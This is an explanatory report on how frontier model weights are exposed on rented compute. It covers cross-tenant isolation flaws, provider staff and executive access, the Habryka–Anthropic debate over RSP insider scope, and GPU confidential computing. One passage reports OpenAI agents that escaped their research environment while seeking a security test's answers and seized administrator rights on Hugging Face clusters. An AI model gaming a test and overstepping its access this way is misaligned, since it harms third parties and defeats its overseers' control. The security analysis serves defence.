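Wiz has found isolation failures at several companies that run many customers' models on shared machines. In 2024, Wiz uploaded a model containing hidden code to Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run models, and found that the code could have given it access to other customers' private models. *The risk in malicious AI models*, published by Wiz, described a critical flaw at Replicate, a similar service.

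The closest case to training is SAP AI Core, a service from the German software company SAP. *SAPwned* describes how Wiz's researchers submitted an ordinary training job, which began with very limited network access. After getting around that limit, they found internal services that required no password, and they gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. Wiz reported this to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP issued a first fix in February, which Wiz bypassed 12 days later, and completed the fix on 15 May. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised.

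In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) later showed what an earlier flaw in the Nvidia toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, could do on live services. At Replicate, they went from their own container to a database that held other customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they obtained credentials for a cluster of 727 machines, which exposed customers' models, source code and passwords. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and Replicate and DigitalOcean worked with Wiz on repairs.

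Frontier developers rarely train on services like these, so the entry methods do not directly apply to them. The steps after each escape are more relevant. The escape gave the researchers access to at most one server, and they reached everyone else's data because the provider had made a shared database, an overly privileged credential or an unprotected internal service accessible from there.

### Networks and dashboards

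SemiAnalysis found the same pattern in 2026 on the kind of clusters that developers do rent. One provider created a separate InfiniBand partition for the testers but left the default partition active, and the testers could see 532 names and endpoints, including other customers' machines. At another provider, the testers' four servers could not reach one another over InfiniBand but could find 80 machines on the network. The provider also left out a key that protects the network's settings, and blamed the rush to get the cluster ready.

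The testers stopped after seeing the machine's name, which is far less access than reading its memory. A monitoring dashboard at a third provider exposed more. It separated tenants only on the screen, and the key behind it gave access to every tenant's logs and measurements. The testers could see other customers' GPU usage, storage usage and project names. Those customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A rival developer could learn a good deal about a training run from this kind of data without access to the weights.

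The worst case was a provider that had put its tenants on a shared Kubernetes control plane, against the advice of the software's maker, and was running software more than two years out of date. Nanos and colleagues requested a second account and showed that they could run their own code in it from their first. One customer on that system sold access to open models, and its users' prompts would also have been exposed.

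SemiAnalysis says that providers met its 90-day limit for fixing everything it reported. It does not name most of the providers or state how many of the 25 failed each test, so the results show that these failures occur but not how common they are. SemiAnalysis also sells research and ratings on the companies it tests.

### Leftover GPU memory

*LeftoverLocals*, published by the American security firm Trail of Bits in January 2024, described GPUs that failed to clear a small, fast region of memory between programs. On an AMD gaming card, the researchers reconstructed a chatbot's replies to another user. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as that user. About 181 megabytes leaked for each question the user asked.

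The researchers observed the flaw on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said that their GPUs were not affected. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, also recorded no sign of it on Nvidia devices, and tests on Intel hardware found none. Most rented training clusters are therefore unaffected, though the tests did not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

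The chatbot in the demonstration also ran on a small open model, not a secret one. The researchers used the leaked fragments to identify the model, then worked from the public copy of its weights instead of stealing them. The full weights were too large to take from the region that leaked.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes for its Instinct data-centre GPUs, the first of them from May 2024. The fixes add a mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears leftover data between them. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once, which gives a provider that shares GPUs among customers a commercial reason to leave it off. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, describes a similar flaw in its Linux drivers. AMD does not believe this flaw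 affects products that use ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing.

### Does single tenancy solve the problem?

Many of these attacks require the attacker to share a machine with the victim, so an obvious remedy is to give each tenant its own machines. CoreWeave says that every node (server) in its Kubernetes service is single-tenant. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers use bare-metal clusters and generally limit the provider to read-only access.

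A developer that can afford dedicated servers should use them. On a server with one customer, a container escape exposes only that customer's own data. While the rental lasts, no other customer can read data left in GPU memory or run a program on the same chip to extract information through side channels.

A single-tenant server is still part of a larger system that other customers use. CoreWeave says its cloud supports multiple tenants, with network segmentation between them and DPUs on "supported Nodes". The most serious shared risk is the management plane, which tenants have in common because a provider cannot economically build a separate one for each customer.

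A flaw in tenant isolation can expose every customer of a cloud service. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published on 30 July 2026, describes such a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft Azure database service that Microsoft also uses for Teams, Copilot and its identity service, Entra ID. Starting from its own database, Wiz got access to a key that could open every customer's account on the service. This included accounts that customers had cut off from the public network, because Wiz had taken over the component that enforced the restriction. Microsoft blocked the attack route within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not finish replacing the design until July 2026. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

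Cosmos DB is not a training cluster, and nothing suggests that it held frontier weights, but a developer with its own GPUs may still depend on the provider's shared services for logins, keys and logs. Google Cloud services have also had flaws that exposed one customer to another. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) described a flaw in a tool for AI work that let an attacker take over another customer's account with minimal interaction. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard* showed how a malicious monitoring page could leak a victim's data when the victim opened it.

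Firmware is a security risk when a server passes from one tenant to the next. By default, Nvidia's data processing units (DPUs) trust whoever administers the server, and on a bare-metal server that is the tenant. SemiAnalysis checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where the tenant could reach the DPU that was supposed to confine it. Wiping the server's disk does not wipe the DPU, so one tenant's changes could still be there for the next. Nvidia offers a stricter mode that blocks this access, and a provider can reinstall the DPU's software between tenants.

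These findings cast doubt on the claim in CoreWeave's *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure* (CISOs are chief information security officers) that DPUs make the boundary part of the hardware, so that "a misconfiguration cannot weaken it". Nvidia's stricter mode is a setting that someone has to choose. CoreWeave may well configure its DPUs correctly, and SemiAnalysis did not name the provider with the exposed one.

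Many customers also still share the same network and repair staff. A dedicated cluster may connect to the same switches as its neighbours, and a technician who works on several clusters can put a drive or cable in the wrong one.

Single tenancy also does not protect a developer from its own software. SecurityWeek reported Wiz's warning that the 2024 toolkit flaw endangered single-tenant systems too, because a user might download a malicious container image. An AI model in training can also be a threat. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were looking for the answers to a security test, escaped its research environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents gained administrator rights on several clusters there before Hugging Face contained them on 13 July, and OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's neighbour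 in a data centre, but the episode means that a frontier developer can endanger its neighbours without intending any harm. Providers should therefore isolate training clusters from everything else as if the tenant were hostile.

### When the provider is the neighbour

The hardest case is a site like SpaceX's Colossus II, where Grok 5 was in training while Anthropic rented capacity. Even if Anthropic had its servers to itself, which is single tenancy in the usual sense, it would still share the site with a competitor that controls the network switches.

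In an ordinary cloud, the provider gains nothing when one customer can see another's machines, so it has good reason to treat this as a fault. At a site like Colossus II, a poorly designed partition could benefit the provider. Even if Anthropic scanned the network and found no other customers' machines, one of the provider's internal teams could still reach Anthropic's servers through the management plane.

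SpaceX has a reason to isolate the two companies' systems well, because Grok's weights need protection from Anthropic's software just as Claude's need protection from SpaceX. However, network rules can block traffic in one direction and allow it in the other, so isolation that protects Grok does not necessarily protect Claude. Because SpaceX is also the provider, Claude's isolation is only as good as the limits on SpaceX's own staff. Separate switches, storage, management systems and administrators for the two companies would be much more convincing than partitions on shared equipment. No public evidence suggests that anyone at the site has crossed from one company's systems into the other's.

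### What a provider can show and a tenant can check

A developer needs more specific evidence of isolation than a general audit report provides, and can collect some of it from its own servers.

| Subject | What the provider can show | What the tenant can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | How quickly it patches each cluster | The versions on its own servers |
| Network | The settings of switches and partitions | Whether its servers can see machines that are not its own |
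| DPUs | The mode of each one, and records of reinstallation between customers | Whether its servers have a management link to the DPU |
| Storage and monitoring | Access rules, and what the keys behind them can open | Whether other tenants' files or figures appear |
| Old data | Records of erasure | What it finds on arrival, but not what happens after it leaves |
| Management plane | Design documents and penetration tests | Almost nothing |

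SemiAnalysis offers a free program that tenants can use to run the version checks. A pass applies only to the cluster tested. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, met the minimum versions for some software but not for Nvidia's driver. Results also differed between two Azure environments.

A tenant's own checks can also miss failures of isolation. If its servers can see other customers' machines, isolation has failed, but another customer may be able to see the tenant's machines even when the tenant cannot see theirs. The best remedy is to attack the tenant's account from a second account, as SemiAnalysis did, but the provider has to agree to it. A tenant also cannot count on noticing an attack, since Trail of Bits found very few ways to detect someone reading leftover memory.

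Providers can also invite outside scrutiny. CoreWeave offers customers documentation of its security and says it commissions independent penetration tests. A developer should ask whether the testers tried to cross from one tenant to another. Together was the only neocloud SemiAnalysis knew of that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. After SemiAnalysis published an earlier finding about visible endpoints at one provider, that provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften the sentence.

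A developer that rents from several providers has to ask each of them these questions. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) points out that no systematic process exists for checking whether a flaw found at one cloud exists at the others, even though they often use the same open-source components.

The management plane is the hardest part to check. Wiz started from an ordinary customer account but had to break into Microsoft's systems to find the Cosmos DB key, and a tenant would normally want the provider's permission before trying that. Unless a developer has negotiated a right to test, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave, it mostly has to rely on the information the provider chooses to share.

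## Access by the provider's own staff and executives

Tenant isolation does little to limit operator access, which is the ability of the provider's staff or systems to read or change a tenant's data. Operator access takes several forms, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

Most operator access is routine administration. Engineers update firmware, replace hypervisors and look for failing GPUs, largely through automated tools that have high privileges on every machine. Few of these engineers need to open a tenant's files, but anyone who can change the software on a server may be able to make it expose the tenant's data.

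Emergency support gives staff more direct access. When a training run stalls, an engineer may get temporary rights to inspect a machine, its logs or a copy of its memory, and providers commonly let staff skip some approvals during a major outage. Technicians don't need an account to handle the hardware. They replace GPUs, drives and cables, and in a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs they do so constantly.

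An executive's order is harder to guard against because the executive may also control the supervisors. Two-person approval depends on the second person objecting to improper access, which is less likely if both people work for the executive who wants the data. A government's legal demand can also override internal rules, and the provider may commit an offence if it refuses.

### Controls at the large clouds

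Amazon removes the means of access. Its Nitro System, which has run AWS's newer servers since 2017, moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards and leaves a very small hypervisor on the main processor. Nobody can log in to the hypervisor. AWS staff can send it only a fixed set of commands. AWS authenticates and logs these commands, and none of them reads a tenant's memory. AWS calls this "no operator access".

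AWS also states in its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying content on a Nitro machine or on an encrypted disk attached to one. This is much stronger than AWS's general customer agreement, which allows access for maintenance. But AWS can revise the service terms too, and the usual cap on its liability still applies. The statement also doesn't cover a checkpoint in AWS's separate object storage.

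The British security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design for AWS and reported in May 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about it. The review covered the architecture and came before AWS launched its Nvidia H100 and Trainium2 machines. Those machines also run on Nitro, and Amazon's safety framework describes its GPU and Trainium training servers as Nitro-based. But AWS writes and signs the Nitro firmware, so a tenant has to trust that no executive could push a harmful change through AWS's internal reviews.

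Google's Access Transparency logs access to a customer's content by Google staff and records the reason, such as a support request or a legal demand. Access Approval also requires staff to get the customer's permission first. Google's documentation lists exceptions, including automated processes, some outages and legal demands. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox similarly lets customers approve or reject a support engineer's request to see their data, and the request expires after four days without an answer. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies, legal demands and engineers who come across customer data by accident while repairing the platform.

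| Control | What it does | Accelerator machines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Gives staff no command that reads a tenant's memory | GPU and Trainium machines run on it | Changes to AWS's own firmware; data in other services |
| Google Access Transparency | Logs staff access and the reason | Covers GPU virtual machines; TPU tenants should check the list of covered services | Reports access only after it has happened |
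| Google Access Approval | Makes staff ask first | Same | Automated processes, some outages, legal demands |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Lets the customer refuse a support request | Covers GPU virtual machines | Emergencies, legal demands, accidental exposure |

The point about TPUs matters because Anthropic rents them from Google in very large numbers. Google's and Microsoft's controls also work only on people who use the official tools, so a technician who removes a drive from a server or an engineer who abuses a monitoring system doesn't trigger an approval request. SpaceX appears to have published no comparable control for its tenants, and CoreWeave's commitment not to access OpenAI's data is contractual.

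### Storm-0558

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, read the email of senior American officials by forging login tokens. A login token is a small signed file that proves to a service who the user is. The group had obtained a 2016 Microsoft signing key meant only for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open business and government accounts.

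The US Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's own staff discovered the intrusion in June 2023, using a detailed type of log that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences.

In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no alert for old keys that were still valid. It never established how the group got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had suggested that the key leaked through a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved when a program fails. It corrected that account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft accepted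 responsibility for the failings in the report, and later moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines.

The Storm-0558 intruders got into customers' email without a Microsoft employee's help, using tokens forged with a Microsoft signing key. Customer Lockbox would not have stopped them, because the tokens made them look like ordinary users and there was no support request to refuse. A provider's central keys can therefore give an outsider the same reach as a very privileged employee. The case concerned email, and a developer that manages its own logins and encryption keys would be less exposed.

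### Digital escorts

The news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The rules required people with access to sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft put "digital escorts" between the engineers and the systems. An engineer abroad described the work, and a US-based escort with a security clearance entered the commands.

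Many of the escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work was not malicious but could not really tell. The arrangement satisfied a rule about who typed the commands, but it relied for security on escorts who often could not judge what they were typing.

Microsoft said its staff and contractors followed government requirements, its global staff had no direct access to customer data, and escorts received training. It also cited an internal review process called Lockbox. Within days of the article, Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced a formal letter of concern and an outside audit. The Pentagon later barred its cloud vendors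 from using staff in China for this work.

ProPublica did not report any theft through the escorts, but its findings show why a developer should ask who approves a technician's work and whether that person understands it. A rule requiring a second person to review work in a training cluster could fail if that person does not understand the work.

### When a government demands the data

American law lets the authorities compel a cloud company to produce data in its possession, custody or control. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies this to data stored abroad. Investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of a customer's files, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer.

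In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened. His answer also applies to a European developer that trains on an American provider's machines.

The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it holds. If the developer alone has the keys to its checkpoints, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. Encrypting checkpoints does not protect the weights in GPU memory during a training run.

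A government might also order a company to redesign its systems. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into its customers' encrypted backups. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. A cloud company whose systems prevent it from reading a tenant's memory could face a similar order, though no such order about model weights is public.

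### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, applied the problem of operator access to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, started from the idea that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. His argument then runs as follows:

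1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The weights of Claude models are in many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give an espionage team practically unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.
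5. Anthropic was therefore probably violating its policy.

Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the lists of cloud regions that offer Claude. This evidence is imperfect because a cloud can pass a request from one region to another. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, confirms that all three companies' platforms served its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6.

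Habryka based his claim about the executive's power on the view that Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in the data centres, or entry logs that the provider could not alter. Even with cameras, Anthropic would have to trust the provider about which machines they were showing. His view is reasonable, but it is a guess about contracts that nobody outside the companies has seen.

The most technical objection was to the claim about physical access. One commenter cited Nitro and the NCC Group review, and argued that Habryka was confusing being near a server with being able to get into it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections a data centre would need against them. He said most of those protections were not yet standard.

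Habryka has the stronger argument, though he did not prove it. NCC Group examined whether AWS staff could reach customer data through Nitro's commands, not whether a team with tools, time and an executive's backing could defeat the hardware. Researchers have since published physical attacks on protected processors, but neither side had evidence about the machines that ran Claude.

Habryka also made a more tentative claim about Microsoft, which had announced on the day of his post that it would host Claude. He understood its data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that more kinds of attackers could get the weights there. The review board's findings on Storm-0558 partly support this, but they concern Microsoft's identity systems in 2023, not its GPU clusters.

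### The replies, and the meaning of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 security standard in every cloud environment, without exception. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support, and said that if so, Anthropic was in compliance. Clinton did not answer the question publicly. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to an amendment of 14 May 2025 as the answer.

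Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said more directly that the amendment put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) amended a footnote about which insiders ASL-3 must stop. The policy's list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop includes "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". The footnote to "internal employees" defines basic insiders as those with no access to systems that process model weights, and sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access or can request it for a limited time. Before the amendment, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the ASL-3 requirement. Afterwards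 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone a state had compromised.

Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. The revision took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a reusable way around a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

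Karnofsky read "insider" broadly, as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and argued that the category makes sense because people with legitimate access are hard to stop wherever they work. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people, and nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that the broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed those numbers and said that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at its partners.

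It then emerged that they were also using different tests of access. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and said that "even after asking around" he was unsure why Anthropic had worded it as it did. This creates a difficulty for Anthropic under either test:

| Test for a "sophisticated insider" | Provider staff outside the policy's scope | Consequence |
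|---|---|---|
| Access to systems that process weights | Potentially every technician and administrator on those systems | The promise about espionage teams excludes the teams best placed to steal |
| Authorised access to the weights | Very few | Anthropic must be highly protected against everyone else at the provider |

Karnofsky guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not confident of that. Another commenter saw a problem with any wide exemption, because criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. A company that cannot withstand its insiders may therefore be unable to withstand organised crime.

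### Was Anthropic in breach?

The wording of version 2.2 favours Habryka's view of who counts as an insider. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" and justified the amendment by saying that few "employees" could steal a model. That reasoning would be odd if the category also included the staff of three cloud companies. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which suggests that the policy covered a provider's data centre.

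A breach is plausible, but that does not establish one. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which leaves room for some attackers to succeed. Habryka would also need to show that a particular provider's safeguards were too weak, and the evidence for that is private.

Habryka proposed three remedies, in order of preference. Anthropic could openly exempt the major compute providers, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the term clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

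### How likely is theft by a provider?

Even if Anthropic did break its policy, the danger might be small. Habryka did not think the choice was especially reckless, and said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

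In an exchange on Twitter, Max Hodak objected that the theft would be a felony and that the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing the weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

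0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

and the expected loss is 0.10 × L, where L is the share of its value that the company would lose if caught. The theft pays whenever L is below 30%. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, it pays only when L is below 6%. The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, which is the number that access logs and outside monitoring are meant to raise. The calculation also leaves out the prospect of prison for the executives, who would bear that cost personally. Habryka's answer was that Volkswagen's managers cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks and with less to gain.

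Providers have different incentives. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so a theft that damaged it would also damage their investments. SpaceX earns a large part of its revenue from Anthropic, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, also directs the development of Grok. He therefore has both the most authority over the data centres and the most direct interest in a competitor's model. Habryka wrote before SpaceX became a provider, but his argument applies to it at least as well. Nobody has presented evidence that any provider has tried to take a tenant's weights.

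For models at this level, Karnofsky worried mostly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. A large cloud company that stole Claude would be unlikely to build a biological weapon with it. This argument is fair for the harms that ASL-3 was designed to prevent, but it is weaker for models that can speed up AI research, because a rival could use stolen weights to advance its own models, and each additional copy gives other thieves another target.

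### The policy in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, as version 3.0, and applied it to all its models. It kept ASL-3 as a name for its current protections but moved the details into periodic risk reports. The February report still includes corporate espionage in the scope of ASL-3 and excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it still defines as "insiders" with access to systems that process weights. Anthropic did not say whether these include a provider's employees, although Karnofsky had said he would seek clarification on this point.

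The February report lists ten security controls, none of which, as published, is clearly a defence against the provider. Many concern Anthropic's own staff and accounts, such as a second employee's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and hourly logins for privileged users. Others limit how fast data can leave a sensitive network or where the cloud may store weights. These limits would slow an intruder with a stolen password, but a provider may administer the network and the storage rules that enforce them.

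Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, deals with rivals more directly. It recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research reach roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, with defences that match the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

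This sentence does not exempt today's providers, because it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It also depends on a regime that does not yet exist, since the White House accord is only voluntary. If a credible regime emerged, Anthropic could treat Google or SpaceX as safe holders of its weights as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, but it would still have commercial reasons to deny them access.

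Version 3.4 also recommends that, at this level of capability, a developer restrict its own employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", so they cannot bypass its rules on using the model. Anthropic recommends no equivalent limit for a provider's chief executive, though its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it.

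Anthropic's second risk report followed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the scope of ASL-3 has not changed, and Anthropic states that no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computing capacity at providers of "uneven security maturity" and because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it closes off other ways of exploiting its models. The risk report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of them.

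The August report also describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. The contractors, like a provider's technicians, had a legitimate role in Anthropic's work but were not its employees.

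The same report disclosed an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that theft of this model would be extremely bad and criticised Anthropic for still leaving state attackers out of scope. The criticism is fair as a judgement of the risk, but Anthropic has at least disclosed this gap, which gives outsiders more to assess than most developers provide.

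### What other developers commit to

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for restricted access, supply chain security and independent audits for its more dangerous models, but does not single out the staff of Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave as possible attackers. OpenAI addressed the risk more directly in a May 2024 article on secure infrastructure, which proposed stronger physical and operational security against insider threats in AI data centres, and hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they reach the GPU. OpenAI's firmest public protection against provider staff remains its contract with CoreWeave.

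Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own machines, so the provider's staff are insiders, whom its framework covers from SL3 upwards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats once a model reaches a high level of risk. Amazon's framework from the same month relies partly on Nitro and is the only one of the four to name a specific technical barrier between data-centre staff and the weights.

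Google, Microsoft and Amazon wrote these frameworks for the models they develop themselves. None of the frameworks commits the company to protecting a tenant's weights from the company's executives to the same standard as its own. Anthropic's protection from those executives therefore depends on its contracts, the access controls each cloud sells to all its customers, and any private arrangements that Clinton declined to discuss.

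## How confidential computing works on GPUs

Confidential computing tries to make it impossible for a provider's administrators to read a tenant's memory, whereas contracts, access logs and approval rules only try to discourage them. The processor sets aside a protected region, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The weights are unencrypted inside the TEE so that the processor can calculate with them. The hardware encrypts them when they leave and blocks access from outside.

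Intel and AMD built trusted execution environments (TEEs) into server CPUs several years before any GPU had one. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU to include a TEE, and customers got early access in July 2023. The idea came partly from copy protection for films. Nvidia's GPUs already kept decoded films in a closed area of memory so that nobody could copy them, and its engineers wondered whether something similar could hold a customer's data.

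### Sending a model to someone else's machine

Suppose a developer wants to run a model with 30 billion weights on a server owned by a provider it does not trust. At 2 bytes per weight, the file is 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one H100. The developer encrypts the file, keeps the key on its own premises and lets the provider store the encrypted copy. It then has to send the key to the machine without revealing it to the provider.

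Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key. Software cannot read the private key, so a provider cannot copy it into an imitation device. Engineers call a component like this a root of trust because every later check depends on it and nothing checks it.

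The provider then switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. Permanent code in the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece checks the next. Old firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the GPU measures the firmware as well, computing a short fingerprint of each piece and storing it where later software cannot overwrite it. The GPU also blocks outside access to most of its memory, to its debugging port, and to its performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the GPU was doing.

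A confidential GPU needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Nvidia recommends the stronger SNP version of SEV. The provider's hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and decides when it runs, but the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot read, and blocks attempts to read it. The developer supplies the software, and the CPU measures the virtual machine's initial state.

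Data has to cross the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, where someone could attach a recording device. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret from anyone listening. They then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 keys on an H100.

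The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Instead, the virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and leaves it in a shared area called a bounce buffer (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Each message has a tag that exposes any alteration, and both ends count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if someone resends it.

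Attestation gives the developer evidence, beyond the provider's word, that these steps have happened. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a key that it derives from its fused secret and the firmware measurements. The developer's verifier program sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so the provider cannot pass off an old report as new. The verifier then follows a chain of certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia, checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares up to 64 measurements from the GPU with the values Nvidia publishes for approved firmware and drivers.

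Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the key then reaches the machine. A program in the virtual machine sends both reports to an outside key service, which the developer runs in this example. The key service has a verifier check them against the developer's policy, sometimes with help from a service that Nvidia or Intel runs. If the reports pass, the key service sends the decryption key directly into the virtual machine over a protected connection. If they fail, it withholds the key, and the provider has only an encrypted file it cannot read.

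The virtual machine decrypts the 60 gigabytes of weights, encrypts them again for the link to the GPU, and sends them. The GPU decrypts the weights, stores them in its protected memory, and starts computing. It encrypts its answers before sending them out. When the job ends, a reset destroys the link's keys and wipes the memory before the next tenant uses the GPU.

| Stage | What the provider sees | Whom or what the developer trusts |
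|---|---|---|
| The encrypted file arrives | 60 gigabytes it cannot read | Its own encryption and key storage |
| The GPU starts in confidential mode | The GPU's identity, firmware version and health | Nvidia's factory, chip design and firmware |
| The virtual machine starts | Its size and usually its starting software, which should contain no secrets | Intel or AMD, and the developer's own software |
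| The CPU and GPU set up their link | Encrypted messages and some technical headers | Nvidia's driver and firmware |
| The verifier checks both reports | That a check took place | Whoever runs the verifier, and the chip makers' published values |
| The key service releases the key | An encrypted message | Its own key service and policy |
| The model runs | The amount and timing of traffic, and the power drawn | All of these, including its own code |

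With confidential computing, the developer relies on the chip makers' products to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, whereas in an ordinary rental it only needs those products to work.

Nvidia also has a continuing role because it publishes the approved measurements, maintains the list of revoked certificates and offers a service that returns a signed pass or fail. Nvidia's terms of September 2026 allow it to collect each GPU's identity and the user's IP address, so it may learn which machines a developer checks and when. A developer can limit this by running its own verifier and keeping local copies of Nvidia's data. A provider that keeps such copies for its tenants must tell them promptly when Nvidia revokes something, and must not stop them from going to Nvidia directly. The provider owes these duties to Nvidia, so a tenant might not be able to enforce them.

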